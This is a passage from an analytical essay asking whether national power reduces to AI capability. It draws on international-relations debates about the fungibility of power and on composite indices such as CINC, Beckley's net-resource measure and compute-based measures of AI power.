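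Eleven months was also very fast, since new vaccines had usually taken years. Governments paid for manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages that they would normally have run one after another. So the bottleneck did ease, mostly because of money and urgency. AI could help to plan a trial and recruit volunteers. It could replace the trial only if it predicted a vaccine's effects well enough for regulators to trust it, and they would need trials to find out whether it did.

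Artillery shells are a harder case because there are too few factories to make them. American plants made about 14,000 155-millimetre shells a month in early 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The US Army set a target of 100,000 a month, but in 2025, after three years and billions of dollars, output was about 40,000. Expansion required machine tools, new production lines and explosives, and the United States had not made its own TNT since 1986. Virtual engineers might have designed the production lines sooner, but workers would still have had to build them.

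Ukraine meanwhile partly made up for its own shortage of shells by making more than a million small drones in 2024 and using many of them against targets it would otherwise have shelled. This is the strongest kind of example for the view that bottlenecks move, because a better idea reduced the need for a scarce input. But the drones needed motors and batteries, many of which came from China, so Ukraine replaced some of its dependence on shell factories with dependence on electronics suppliers.

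In both cases, cleverness helped most where it changed the method, but the new method still needed physical inputs or time. Aschenbrenner's self-building robot factories would weaken this objection, since AI could then add to $K$ directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects rapid technological progress to lead to this kind of "industrial explosion". It allows for lags of a few years before extra research produces new technology, but argues that these would only delay the acceleration. A delayed gain could still be useless to a state whose rival acts during those years.

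### Equal AI, unequal gains

Suppose that two states each increase their AI from 1 to 100, but one has three times as much of everything else. The formula, again with equal weights, gives these increases in output:

| Elasticity | Gain with $K=1$ | Gain with $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| Infinite | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The two states gain equally only if AI is a perfect substitute for everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, the better-supplied state gains more than four times as much from the same AI. It could reach an output of 2 with 1.5 units of AI, while the other state could not exceed an output of 2 with any amount of AI. $K$ includes reorganized offices and trained staff as well as steel and electricity, so a state can be badly supplied without being poor in natural resources.

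National power reduces to AI capability only if other inputs stop mattering. That requires either abundant AI and an elasticity of substitution above one between AI and other inputs, or AI that can quickly produce or buy whatever is missing. At an elasticity of exactly one, tripling the other inputs multiplies output by 1.7 however much AI a state has. Most estimates for the wider economy are below one. Estimates for AI research range from about zero to 2.58, but AI research needs far less steel than a navy does, so they may not apply to military power.

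In peacetime, a state can buy the inputs it lacks, for example by selling AI services and importing steel. But if AI and steel are complements, abundant AI becomes cheap relative to steel. In a competitive market with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 100 units of AI and one unit of everything else, the owners of the AI receive about 1% of the income and the owners of the other inputs receive the rest. A country with shipyards or spare electricity could therefore profit a great deal from AI that somebody else developed.

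Weak links also make a state easier to harm. If a state with the same elasticity and the same 100 units of AI loses half of its other inputs, its output falls by almost exactly half. Jones warns that someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system, and that damage to one link can be very harmful when everything else depends on it. A state may be able to use AI to shut down a rival's port even if that AI cannot make up for the state's own shortage of ships.

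## Can power gained in one field be used in another?

A state that can use AI to shut down a rival's port has some power over that rival. Threatening to do so might make the rival end a naval blockade. It is less clear whether the same threat would make the rival lower its tariffs, and the threat would not work against a landlocked country. The claim that national power reduces to AI capability therefore depends on whether power carries over between issues and between countries.

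Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. Much of the argument is about how closely power resembles money.

### Power as money

The sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the comparison between power and money in "On the Concept of Political Power" (1963). People accept banknotes, which are worthless as paper, because they trust others to accept them too. Parsons thought a leader's commands work similarly. Most people obey because they accept the leader's right to give orders, so the leader does not have to bribe or threaten each of them. Force stays in reserve, like the gold that once backed paper money. Parsons was mainly describing politics within a society, where laws determine whose orders are binding.

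The political scientist Karl Deutsch also applied the comparison between power and money to states, likening prestige to credit. A state with a reputation for strength can get its way without fighting, just as a customer with good credit can buy without cash. According to Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*, a handbook chapter that reviews the debate, John Mearsheimer later called power the currency of great-power politics. He measures power by military assets, above all armies, because armies can conquer and hold land.

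Kenneth Waltz reached a similar position without relying on the comparison. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he ranked states by their combined population, territory, resources, economy, military strength, stability and competence. He held that these capabilities "cannot be sectored and separately weighed" because states have no world government to protect them and must use all their capabilities to serve their interests. For example, a rich state can pay for an army and use it to protect its trade.

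Baldwin objects that Waltz offers neither argument nor evidence for this. That is a little harsh, since the need for self-reliance is an argument. But that need only explains why states would want to combine their capabilities. A government may want to turn its farmland into influence over another country's interest rates and have no way to do it.

### Power over whom, and over what

Baldwin made the most thorough attack on the comparison in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). He treats power as a kind of causation, in which one actor, A, gets another, B, to do something B would not otherwise do. On this view, "China has power" is incomplete in the same way as "smoking causes", because it leaves out the effect.

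A complete description of actor A's power must give at least its scope (the matters on which A can change others' behaviour) and its domain (the actors whose behaviour A can change). Baldwin's handbook chapter suggests that Japan may have more influence on economic matters than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse. Russia's influence has a smaller domain than the Soviet Union's had. Analysts can also ask how likely A is to succeed and what each side gives up. A state can gain on one of these measures while losing on another.

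Nobody can tell whether something is a power resource without making assumptions about who is trying to get whom to do what. Baldwin calls a set of such assumptions a "policy-contingency framework", a term he borrows from the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout. Oil and uranium were not power resources before anyone had a use for them. Bombers with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in quickly rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea captured in 1968.

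A resource that helps in one situation can also do harm in another. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with a nuclear attack would certainly lose. A more realistic example is that having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

Money avoids these problems because it serves both as a medium of exchange and as a standard of value. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy factories, and the prices show how many:

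$$\text{factories per oil field} = \frac{p_{\text{field}}}{p_{\text{factory}}}.$$

In Baldwin's example, nobody can give an exchange ratio between nuclear deterrence and leadership of the developing world, because neither has a price and a state can't sell one to buy the other. *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) treats the missing common denominator as "a real-world constraint to be lived with", not as a problem that better measurement could solve.

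States exchange favours across fields. Guzzini (1993) explains in *Structural power* that Baldwin compares this to barter, with social norms giving a rough idea of what counts as a fair swap. But barter requires each side to want what the other has, so a government that wants to trade spare tanks for fishing rights must find a coastal state that wants tanks.

The difference also affects how a state should prepare for the future. A household that saves money is preparing for a broken boiler, a lawsuit and a lost job. A state can't save up power in the same way, because preparing for one contingency may leave it worse off in another. One of Baldwin's examples is a country that aims at self-sufficiency and then has less to bargain with in trade talks. A government that builds up AI now and plans to decide later what to use it for is assuming that AI can be saved like money.

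Power can still carry over from one field to another. Baldwin thinks analysts could rank resources by how often they work, on how many people and for how many purposes. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would rank near the top. But no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is in a market. He therefore recommends assuming that a resource works only in particular situations until there is evidence that it works more widely. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye shared many of his doubts, but they started from the opposite assumption and looked for exceptions.

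### The paradox of unrealized power

Powerful states often fail to get their way with weak ones. Baldwin calls this the "paradox of unrealized power", and his main example is the American defeat in Vietnam. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025) similarly argues that the United States has repeatedly failed to turn its overwhelming military superiority into political success. It cites Madeleine Albright, who asked Colin Powell in a 1993 debate about Bosnia what the point of such a superb military was if the country couldn't use it.

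When a powerful state fails to get its way, the usual explanation is that it lacked the skill or will to convert its resources into influence. Baldwin compares this explanation to saying that the state held good cards and played them badly. He prefers to say that it held a great bridge hand but was playing poker. American forces were well suited to deterring a Soviet attack on the United States, which is a different task from winning the loyalty of Vietnamese villagers.

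Baldwin makes the familiar objection that an analyst can always blame a defeat on a lack of skill or will. He imagines one who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats lost World War III and concludes that its leaders must have lacked commitment. If skill and will affect the result, they belong in the original estimate of the country's power.

Baldwin also thinks the usual explanation, failed conversion, directs attention to the wrong actor. Suppose A threatens to beat B, and B is a masochist. Someone who accepts that explanation will examine how clumsily A made the threat, although no amount of skill would have helped. He concludes that if B's values make it impossible for A to influence B, analysts should never have credited A with potential power over B.

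Baldwin's explanation can be misused in a similar way, because an analyst can say after any defeat that the loser's resources were wrong for the situation. Guzzini raises the related problem that if analysts keep adding conditions to the definition of a resource until it always works, power explains every outcome except those due to luck. Analysts can guard against both problems by specifying in advance whom a resource is supposed to influence and on what matter.

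Baldwin's argument also complicates the five-step chain from compute to outcomes. The share lost in turning compute into a better model may be fairly stable, but the influence that resources produce differs with each target and issue. Sometimes a resource reduces influence because it makes the target less willing to cooperate.

### Art and Baldwin on military force

In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, the political scientist Robert Art (1996) argued that military power is useful well beyond war. No authority stands above states to stop a dispute from turning violent, so military strength affects negotiations even when nobody mentions it. Art still considered force less versatile than wealth or political skill.

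Art described two ways that force affects other fields. One is spillover, in which a military arrangement changes what happens in another field. After the Second World War, for example, American troops protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union. Their presence also gave France less reason to fear a German recovery. Without any need for threats, this made it easier for the two countries to pool their coal and steel industries in the 1950s.

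In linkage, a state deliberately makes its behaviour on a military matter depend on what another state does about something else. In the 1960s, the United States was short of gold, and keeping troops in West Germany sent dollars abroad. American officials made clear that the troops protecting West Germany might leave if the Germans did not help. West Germany bought American weapons to offset the cost, and in 1967 the head of its central bank made a concession on monetary policy, promising in writing not to exchange the bank's dollars for American gold.

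The West German case is good evidence for linkage, but it also fits Baldwin's insistence that domain matters. In the same years, the United States had troops in France and wanted the French to stop exchanging dollars for gold. President Charles de Gaulle kept buying gold, and in 1966 he told the American forces to leave. The resource and the issue were the same in both countries, but West Germany, which bordered the Soviet bloc, thought it needed the troops, while France thought it could do without them.

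Baldwin replied to Art in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999). Among other things, he disputed the claim, which Waltz also made, that power becomes more fungible as a state gets more of it. Baldwin notes in his handbook chapter that rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. Fungibility concerns what a given amount of a resource can do, so having more of the resource doesn't change it.

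Baldwin is right about resources, but Waltz may have been writing about states. A strong state usually has many kinds of capability, so if its army is no use in a dispute, it can try trade, aid or diplomacy. The state is then versatile even if none of its resources is. This does little to support the claim that national power reduces to AI capability, because the versatility comes from having a variety of resources.

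Running more copies of the same AI model is like having more dollars, but a better model can do kinds of work that the old one couldn't. Its owner can use it for tasks as different as planning a blockade and drafting a treaty. Success still depends on whether a neighbour gives in to the blockade or signs the treaty.

Baldwin more broadly criticizes the belief that force is central to international politics. To show that force is especially useful, a researcher would have to compare it with other instruments used on the same goals and targets. Without that comparison, a 34% success rate for economic sanctions could mean that governments are foolish to use them or that no instrument does better. Baldwin found little reliable data for such comparisons. Spillover and linkage are not unique to force, since a state can also use trade to win a military base.

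Art answered Baldwin in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). As Guzzini describes his position, Art accepted that nobody can measure capabilities cleanly, but thought it absurd to deny that leaders sometimes get a rough sense of each other's strength. The two still disagree partly about where to start. Baldwin never denied that resources have some fungibility, and Art's cases are the kind of evidence Baldwin asked for. But a few successful linkages don't show how often linkage works, and neither scholar had a count of the failures.

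### Why a balance of power needs a common unit

Many realists, who see international politics mainly as a competition for power and security, expect states to balance against any state that becomes too strong. This theory can explain events only if someone can tell which side is stronger overall. Guzzini argues that the theory therefore requires power to be fungible. If one country has a billion people and another runs the world's reserve currency, a theorist needs a common measure for these two kinds of power before saying whether the countries balance each other.

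Realists can avoid adding unlike kinds of power together by counting only armed forces, but then their theory covers only military contests and assumes that the ability to win wars matters most. If they extend it to trade or technology, they face the same problem as indices of national power.

Raymond Aron, himself a realist, argued in the 1960s that economists can reduce people's many aims to a single scale because real economies already use money to compare them. Politics has no equivalent, he said, so a state that maximizes power is not like a consumer who maximizes satisfaction. Waltz replied that the lack of a common measure is a practical problem in applying the theory. Guzzini (in *Structural power*) thinks this reply misses the point, because Aron was denying that the economic theory has a political counterpart at all.

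Art's observation that leaders find rough measures is a better defence, since theories often work with rough measures. Guzzini replies that such measures depend on agreement. Diplomats must first agree on what counts as power, and any of them can later challenge that agreement. If governments came to treat AI as the main sign of rank, a country with a large lead in AI might receive deference even in matters where its AI was no use. It could lose that deference just as easily if other governments changed their minds.

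Guzzini also points out a drawback of Baldwin's approach. If every statement about power has to specify a target and a matter, analysts may end up with many narrow cases and few predictions. Baldwin replies that they can define contingencies as broadly as they like, as long as they state the definition, and can ignore remote ones such as a war between the United States and Canada. So "influence over small allies' choice of technology" specifies an acceptable scope and domain, but "influence" alone doesn't.

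### Whose behaviour a lead in AI could change

A state with better AI than its rivals could try to influence other governments by offering or withholding access to models or chips, or by threatening to use AI-enabled weapons.

The power to withhold depends on how badly the target needs access. Baldwin defines dependence by what a country would lose by going without something, which may have little to do with how much of it the country buys. A country that imports a great deal of sand is not dependent on its supplier if sand is easy to get elsewhere. Let $v$ be the yearly value of access to the target, $s$ the share of that value it could replace from other sources, $p$ the probability it gives to the threat being real, and $c$ the yearly cost to it of doing what the threatening state wants. It has a reason to give in only if

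$$p\,(1-s)\,v > c.$$

In a hypothetical case, a country gets $10 billion a year in value from a foreign supplier's AI and could replace 80% of it. If the supplier threatens to cut off access, and the country thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is real, it would make concessions worth up to $1 billion a year. If the AI then becomes twice as valuable but competitors improve enough to replace 90% of that value, the limit is still $1 billion. A lead in AI therefore gives a supplier leverage only to the extent that others can't replace what it provides.

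The formula assumes that the target can put a value on the concession. It may be able to do so for a tariff or a procurement contract. For a province or the survival of its government, Aron's objection applies, and the target may refuse to concede no matter how much AI it would lose.

Withholding models and withholding chips also take effect at different speeds. Within hours, a supplier can cut off a model that runs on its own computers, although it can't recall an open model that the target has already downloaded. Chips that the target already owns keep working, so an export ban mostly limits what the target can do in later years. Chip controls are therefore better for slowing a rival than for winning a quick concession.

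In both cases, the most exposed countries are those with little AI of their own, many of them friendly to the supplier. A rival with its own models can replace more of what it loses, and may also have something to withhold in return. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, many of them Chinese. China then announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics and weapons manufacturers need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China was behind in AI chips, but it used its position in minerals to win a concession on American technology policy.

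Threats to withhold access can also become less effective over time. The 18-day block on two of Anthropic's models gave every foreign customer a reason to arrange a second supplier, and each customer that does so raises its own $s$. The block was an order to a company, so it did not test whether such a cut-off can change a foreign government's behaviour.

Offers of access have worked better in at least one case. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 had agreed to give up Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology. G42 wanted technology that few others could supply, and the concession was closely related to AI. Getting the United Arab Emirates to change its oil production in return for chips would be a much stronger test of fungibility.

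Baldwin complains that scholars of power have neglected rewards in favour of punishments. A successful threat may cost nothing to carry out, because the target has given in, but a successful offer has to be paid for. Access to AI is relatively cheap to give if the supplier has chips to spare. It makes the recipient more dependent later, but also more capable, which matters if the two countries fall out.

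Force in theory has the widest scope, since a state can attach a threat of harm to any demand, but the threat is believable only if the demand is important enough. Few governments would believe that an ally was about to disable their electricity grid over a fishing quota, and the threat alone might end the alliance. The relationship between two states also affects how useful one's weapons are against the other. Guzzini observes that Luxembourg does not fear the nuclear missiles of its neighbour France.

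AI-enabled hacking is also hard to use as a threat. To prove that it can break into a rival's systems, a state may have to reveal how, and then the rival can repair the flaw. The rival can also pretend not to care. When President Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin feigned indifference. Guzzini notes that this reduced the weapon's value as a bargaining chip.

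| Instrument | Most promising targets | Most promising matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding models | Countries with few substitutes | Technology policy, trade, minor diplomatic votes | Targets find other suppliers |
| Withholding chips | Countries trying to build their own AI | Slowing a military or industrial programme | Slow to take effect, and rivals can retaliate |
| Offering access | Countries that want AI and can't build it | Choice of suppliers, security rules, investment | Strengthens the recipient |
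| Threatening force | Adversaries that can't retaliate | Military disputes and survival | Hard to believe over small matters |

Aschenbrenner avoids most of these limits by assuming a lead so large that no rival could resist. Such a lead could give a state power over many adversaries on many matters. It would still be less useful for obtaining work that people do badly under duress, such as research, or information they can quietly withhold, such as intelligence about a third country.

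For smaller leads, AI probably belongs fairly high on Baldwin's ranking, because it can produce money and information, both near the top. It is probably more fungible than an aircraft carrier. But access to AI influences only governments that want it and can't easily get it elsewhere, whereas almost every government can use money. Even money is much less fungible in politics than in a shop, since few governments would sell a province at any price.

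## Can national power be measured by adding up capabilities?

Baldwin argued that governments can't exchange one kind of power for another at a known rate. If he is right, anyone who wants a single figure for a state's power has to invent the rate. Analysts have been doing this for decades because governments want to know who is ahead. Each of their formulas is a guess at the function $F$ in $P = F(A, X)$, where $P$ is power, $A$ is AI capability and $X$ is everything else. Most of the formulas are older than modern AI and leave it out.

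### The main formulas

Researchers on war most often measure national power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). J. David Singer and colleagues introduced it in 1972 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts since 1816. A state's CINC score is the average of its share of the world total for each of six resources: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

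$$\text{CINC} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{x_i}{\text{world total of } x_i}$$

The Composite Index of National Capability gives every resource the same weight, so gaining 1% of the world's steel production makes up for losing 1% of the world's soldiers. In 2012, China scored about 22% and the United States about 14%. China made almost half of the world's steel that year and the United States less than 6%. If the index had left out steel, the two countries would have been nearly level, at about 17% and 16%.

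Ray Cline, a former senior official at the CIA, proposed a formula in 1975 that also includes how well a state uses its resources:

$$P = (C + E + M) \times (S + W)$$

Cline's formula multiplies a state's material resources, $C + E + M$, by $S + W$, where $C$ is "critical mass" (population and territory), $E$ is economic strength, $M$ is military strength, $S$ is strategy and $W$ is national will. For an ordinary state, $S + W$ is about 1. A state with 100 points of material resources but only 0.6 for strategy and will scores 60. A state with 50 points and a multiplier of 1.3 scores higher, at 65. Multiplying makes sense because an army is of little use to a government that is unwilling to deploy it. But Cline set $S$ and $W$ by judgment, which makes it easy to explain a defeat afterwards by saying the state lacked the will to win.

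Chinese researchers began to publish measures of "comprehensive national power" in the 1980s. Hu Angang and Men Honghua of Tsinghua University produced a well-known version in 2002. They calculated each country's share of the world total for 23 indicators, from energy production to scientific papers, and combined the shares in a weighted sum. China came second in 1998 with about a third of the American score. Hu later announced that China had overtaken the United States in about 2012, and in 2018 a group of Tsinghua graduates petitioned the university to dismiss him. CINC also ranked China ahead by then, but it relies partly on steel output, so it would have persuaded few of Hu's critics.

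### Gross and net resources

All three formulas count gross resources, meaning what a state has before it pays its costs. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that this is misleading and that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A large population produces a lot, but feeding, policing and caring for it takes money that the government can't then spend on a navy. Gross measures also overstate the value of inefficient industry. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese villagers made millions of tonnes of mostly useless iron in backyard furnaces, and measuring output by tonnage would count all of it as strength.

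Since few countries publish a full list of their liabilities, Beckley uses a shortcut:

$$P = \text{GDP} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}$$

GDP represents the size of the economy, and GDP per head represents how efficiently the country uses its resources. If two countries have the same GDP but one has ten times the population, multiplying GDP by GDP per head gives the more populous country a tenth of the other's power.

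The shortcut of multiplying GDP by GDP per capita has some odd results. Suppose a rich country has a GDP of 10 and a population of 1, which gives it a score of 100. It then acquires a poor province with a GDP of 2 and a population of 4. Its new score is $12^2/5$, or about 29. The country has more money and more people than before, but its measured power has fallen by 71%.

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz (2020) subtract liabilities more directly. Their "surplus domestic product" is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive, at about $3 per person per day. By this measure, a poor province adds to a state's power as long as its people produce more than they need to survive.

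How the United States and China compare depends heavily on the measure. The table uses the International Monetary Fund's 2025 estimates, except for CINC and compute. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for China's generally lower prices.

| Measure | American score divided by Chinese score |
|---|---|
| CINC (2012) | 0.64 |
| GDP at PPP | 0.75 |
| Surplus domestic product at PPP | 0.77 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 1.6 |
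| GDP × GDP per head at PPP | 2.3 |
| AI computing power added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7 |
| GDP × GDP per head at market exchange rates | 10 |

Depending on the measure, China is either well ahead of the United States or has a tenth of its power. Even the two net measures rank different countries first. Subtracting three dollars a day barely changes the comparison, because it is a small part of what an average Chinese worker now produces, whereas Beckley's formula lowers China's score for its large population.

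### The weighting problem

Adding AI to an index makes the choice of weights more important, because countries' shares of AI are so unequal. For example, state A might have 60% of the world's compute, 15% of its industry and 10% of its military personnel, while state B has 10%, 35% and 25%.

| Method | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.283 | 0.233 |
| Weights of 0.2 for compute, 0.5 for industry and 0.3 for personnel | 0.225 | 0.270 |
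| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three shares multiplied together) | 0.208 | 0.206 |

A leads with equal weights, B leads with the second set of weights, and the two nearly tie with the geometric mean. A leads whenever compute's weight is above about 26%, if industry and personnel split the rest. Someone who already believes that AI decides national power will give compute more weight than that, so their index will rank A first because of what they already believed.

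Adding also assumes that resources can replace one another at a fixed rate, however scarce one of them becomes, which means that the elasticity of substitution is infinite. If A lost all its industry and personnel but its share of compute rose to 85%, its equal-weighted score would still be 0.283.

A geometric mean has an elasticity of substitution of one. A state with no soldiers scores zero however many chips it has, and with three equally weighted resources, 10% more of any one raises the score by about 3%. This is more plausible than a sum for a war, but it can also mislead. Singapore would score close to zero on any geometric mean that included steel production, even though it can buy steel.

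Beckley's formula avoids weights only in appearance. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln P = \ln(\text{GDP}) + \ln(\text{GDP per head}),$$

so size and efficiency have equal weights. Nothing in the argument for counting net resources requires them to be equal.

Even weights that are right for one period may be wrong for the next. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, argue that major innovations change the "coefficients" of power. Railways made steel more important, and modern navies made oceans less useful as a defence. Daniels and Chang expect AI to make population less important, because machines will take over routine mental work, and to make good scientists and engineers more important.

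CINC still gives steel a sixth of the total weight. Replacing steel with compute would reverse the ranking of the United States and China, with the United States scoring about 25% and China about 16%. This is only an illustration, because it combines 2012 figures for the other five resources with Epoch AI's compute estimates from a different year.

### How well the measures predict who wins

One way to choose between formulas is to see which best predicts who gets their way. Beckley compared GDP, CINC and his own measure against the results of disputes and wars over about two centuries. He also studied long rivalries in which one country had more gross resources and the other more net resources, such as China and Britain in the nineteenth century. These rivalries are the most useful cases because the measures predict different winners. Beckley found that net resources did better in both tests.

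That result shows which simple measure is best, but not whether any of them is good. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the standard one. Researchers usually compare two states by their capability ratio, which is one state's share of their combined CINC scores:

$$\frac{\text{CINC}_A}{\text{CINC}_A + \text{CINC}_B}$$

Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to wars. Most of these disputes end without a clear winner, so a forecaster who ignored power and always predicted a stalemate would usually be right, and using the ratio would hardly improve the forecasts.

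They then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. Instead of fixing the weights in advance, they let the computer find whatever combinations of the resources best predicted past outcomes. The result, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, gives the chances that each side will win or that neither will. It was an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. (An order of magnitude better than almost nothing can still be modest. If the ratio removed 2% of a guesser's error, a score ten times as good would remove 20%.)

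Since both measures use the same data, the capability ratio must lose a lot of useful information. Steel may matter more in some periods than others, or soldiers may matter only when a state can equip them. An average with fixed weights can't represent either possibility. When Carroll and Kenkel used the new score to repeat a 2008 study of war by William Reed and colleagues, their conclusion contradicted the original one.

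The DOE score compares pairs of states, so it may not yield a ranking of nations. It can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, which a single index number can't represent. If the relationships between states do form such cycles, no choice of weights for the index will produce a correct ranking.

A test of a related question gives adding more credit. *Predicting the costs of war* used machine learning to predict battle deaths in fatal disputes and wars between 1816 and 2007. The best method, a random forest, combines many decision trees and so allows the effect of one resource to depend on another. It did 25% better than a model with no predictors and 9% better than a linear model, which just adds up the predictors with the best available weights. If both percentages refer to the same measure of error, the linear model did about 18% better than having no predictors, because

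$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.25}{1 - 0.09} \approx 0.18.$$

Adding capabilities achieved roughly 70% of the improvement, but the weights, unlike CINC's, were fitted to the data. Adding may also predict the number of deaths better than it predicts the winner, since bigger armies have more people to lose.

Other researchers have tried to improve predictions by measuring how well governments use their resources. *The War Ledger* (1980), by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, added an index of how effectively a government extracts resources from its society. Its chapter "Davids and Goliaths" uses the index to explain how some apparently weaker states won wars. The index relies on taxes, which are easier to measure than Cline's national will, and researchers don't have to guess at them after a defeat. But the chapter covers only a few wars, which a new variable could easily fit by chance.

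All these tests make power look less important than it is, because states choose their disputes. Luxembourg doesn't threaten the United States, for example, so the most one-sided contests never enter the data. The disputes that do occur are more evenly matched or involve a weaker state with some advantage that the index has missed. An index that is bad at predicting the outcomes of disputes could therefore still be good at predicting which states won't risk starting one.

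### Measures made for AI

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is the best-known national ranking for AI. The version released in November 2024 compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, including research papers, private investment, new laws and public opinion. The United States came first, China second and the United Kingdom third. Users can change the weights, which is a good answer to the weighting problem for a curious reader, but a government's advisers could each choose different weights and get different rankings.

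Stanford offers the tool as a measure of AI activity, not national power. An indicator such as the number of AI laws has no obvious connection to a country's ability to get what it wants from other countries. Nobody appears to have tested whether countries with higher scores prevail more often in disputes or negotiations.

Some researchers have decided against a combined score. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* compares seven countries and the European Union, but describes their compute, economies and talent separately. It lists the computing facilities that public sources document but doesn't present them as national totals, because companies rarely disclose everything they own or how fully they use it. Estimates of the AI workforce can't be combined into one ranking because sources define AI jobs differently.

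Counting compute by country is simpler, but it requires deciding which country each chip belongs to. Clancy and Naugle recount that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. The lost compute was Emirati if counted by location and American if counted by ownership, and the customers who lost service may have been in neither country. The attack also shows why Beckley's distinction matters for AI. A data centre within range of a neighbour's drones needs air defences, and a gross count of chips leaves out their cost.

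Clancy and Naugle have gone furthest in treating compute as a unit of power. In June 2026, they proposed four measures of "national power in agentic AI":

1. The computing power a nation can use to run AI, in zettaFLOPS.
2. The number of advanced models it has in the newest generation.
3. The number it has in the last three generations.
4. The number it has in all generations.

One proposal for measuring national AI capability is based on how air forces are compared. A small fleet of the latest fighters can beat a larger fleet of much older ones, so a count of aircraft is misleading unless it separates the generations. A nation that has built aircraft for decades also has experience that a newcomer can't buy. The proposal includes a separate measure of AI sovereignty, which is the percentage of a nation's compute and models that it controls itself.

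The comparison with aircraft is a good argument against using zettaFLOPS alone. But the last three measures overlap, so adding them up would count each of the newest models three times. They also give a country a higher score for five similar models than for one excellent one. Nobody yet knows what separates one generation of agentic AI from the next, and Clancy and Naugle say they chose their figure of five new models per generation arbitrarily.

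Measuring power in zettaFLOPS still depends on several choices, even though it looks more objective. Clancy and Naugle credit each Nvidia H100 chip with 4 petaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS). The Japanese supercomputer ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. *An Evaluation Framework* gives its peak as 6.22 exaFLOPS (6,220 petaFLOPS), or about 1 petaFLOPS per chip. The Japanese figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers. A country could therefore roughly quadruple its measured power by reporting the same chips in a different number format.

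Peak speed is also much higher than what users get. Clancy and Naugle assume that chips serving users work at 40% of capacity, and that slow memory then cuts useful output to 10% of that, so one petaFLOPS of peak speed would deliver 0.04. (Their worked example gives 0.4, apparently because it leaves out the second step.) They say the share left after the memory step may be anywhere from 1% to 30%. This thirtyfold range is wider than the gap between American and Chinese compute, although the two countries are unlikely to be at opposite ends of it.

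Their data on individual sites has similar gaps. They started with 19 large data centre projects in Epoch AI's records and kept the 11 with complete figures. Ten of these are American and one, run by Alibaba, is Chinese. The 11 sites have about 12 zettaFLOPS in total, of which the Alibaba site has 0.67. Xinhua put China's total AI compute in September 2026 at about 2.6 zettaFLOPS, so treating the listed sites as a national total would miss most of China's compute.

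Clancy and Naugle checked part of their method against evidence. Their estimates of how long developers took to train well-known models ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported times, with an average of 1.05. This suggests that their arithmetic about chips is roughly right. The comparison does not test whether zettaFLOPS bring a nation influence, and they describe their measures as "notional and qualitative only".

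A proper test would be difficult for now. Carroll and Kenkel could use almost two centuries of disputes to learn how much each resource matters. Large-scale AI compute has existed for only a few years, and most of it is in two countries that have not fought each other in that time. Any weight an index gives to compute in 2026 is therefore a guess about the future.

In 2021, Daniels and Chang thought access to compute could become a new primary source of international influence, and that defence planners might one day count AI chips the way they once counted young men of military age. But they argued that power always depends on context and that earlier measures had done badly outside the cases they were designed for, and they didn't propose an index of their own. They point out that in 1938 Japan had about half of the United States' population and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built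 a navy that could challenge the American one.

They also warned that the US government's own supercomputers were mostly specialized for other work and would be hard to use for AI. A national total that included these machines would overstate what the country could do with AI. They said a state needs data, skilled people and well-adapted organizations, as well as compute, to benefit from AI. The first three can't be measured in zettaFLOPS.

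### What simple indices are good for

A simple index has advantages that a better predictor lacks. Anyone can recalculate a CINC score with a pocket calculator and see exactly why it changed. It is much harder to explain why the DOE score favours one side. Simple formulas also need little data, so researchers can apply them to 1820 as well as 2020. And because nobody fitted CINC to any outcomes, it can't be overfitted to peculiarities of the past, as a complicated model may be.

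Simple indices are also better suited to tracking slow changes, such as Germany overtaking Britain, than to predicting single events. Power transition theory, which holds that major wars become more likely as a rising state catches up with the leading one, relies on CINC or GDP. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, considers the theory effective at explaining competition between states but poor at predicting particular conflicts, because such broad measures leave out factors such as doctrine and readiness.

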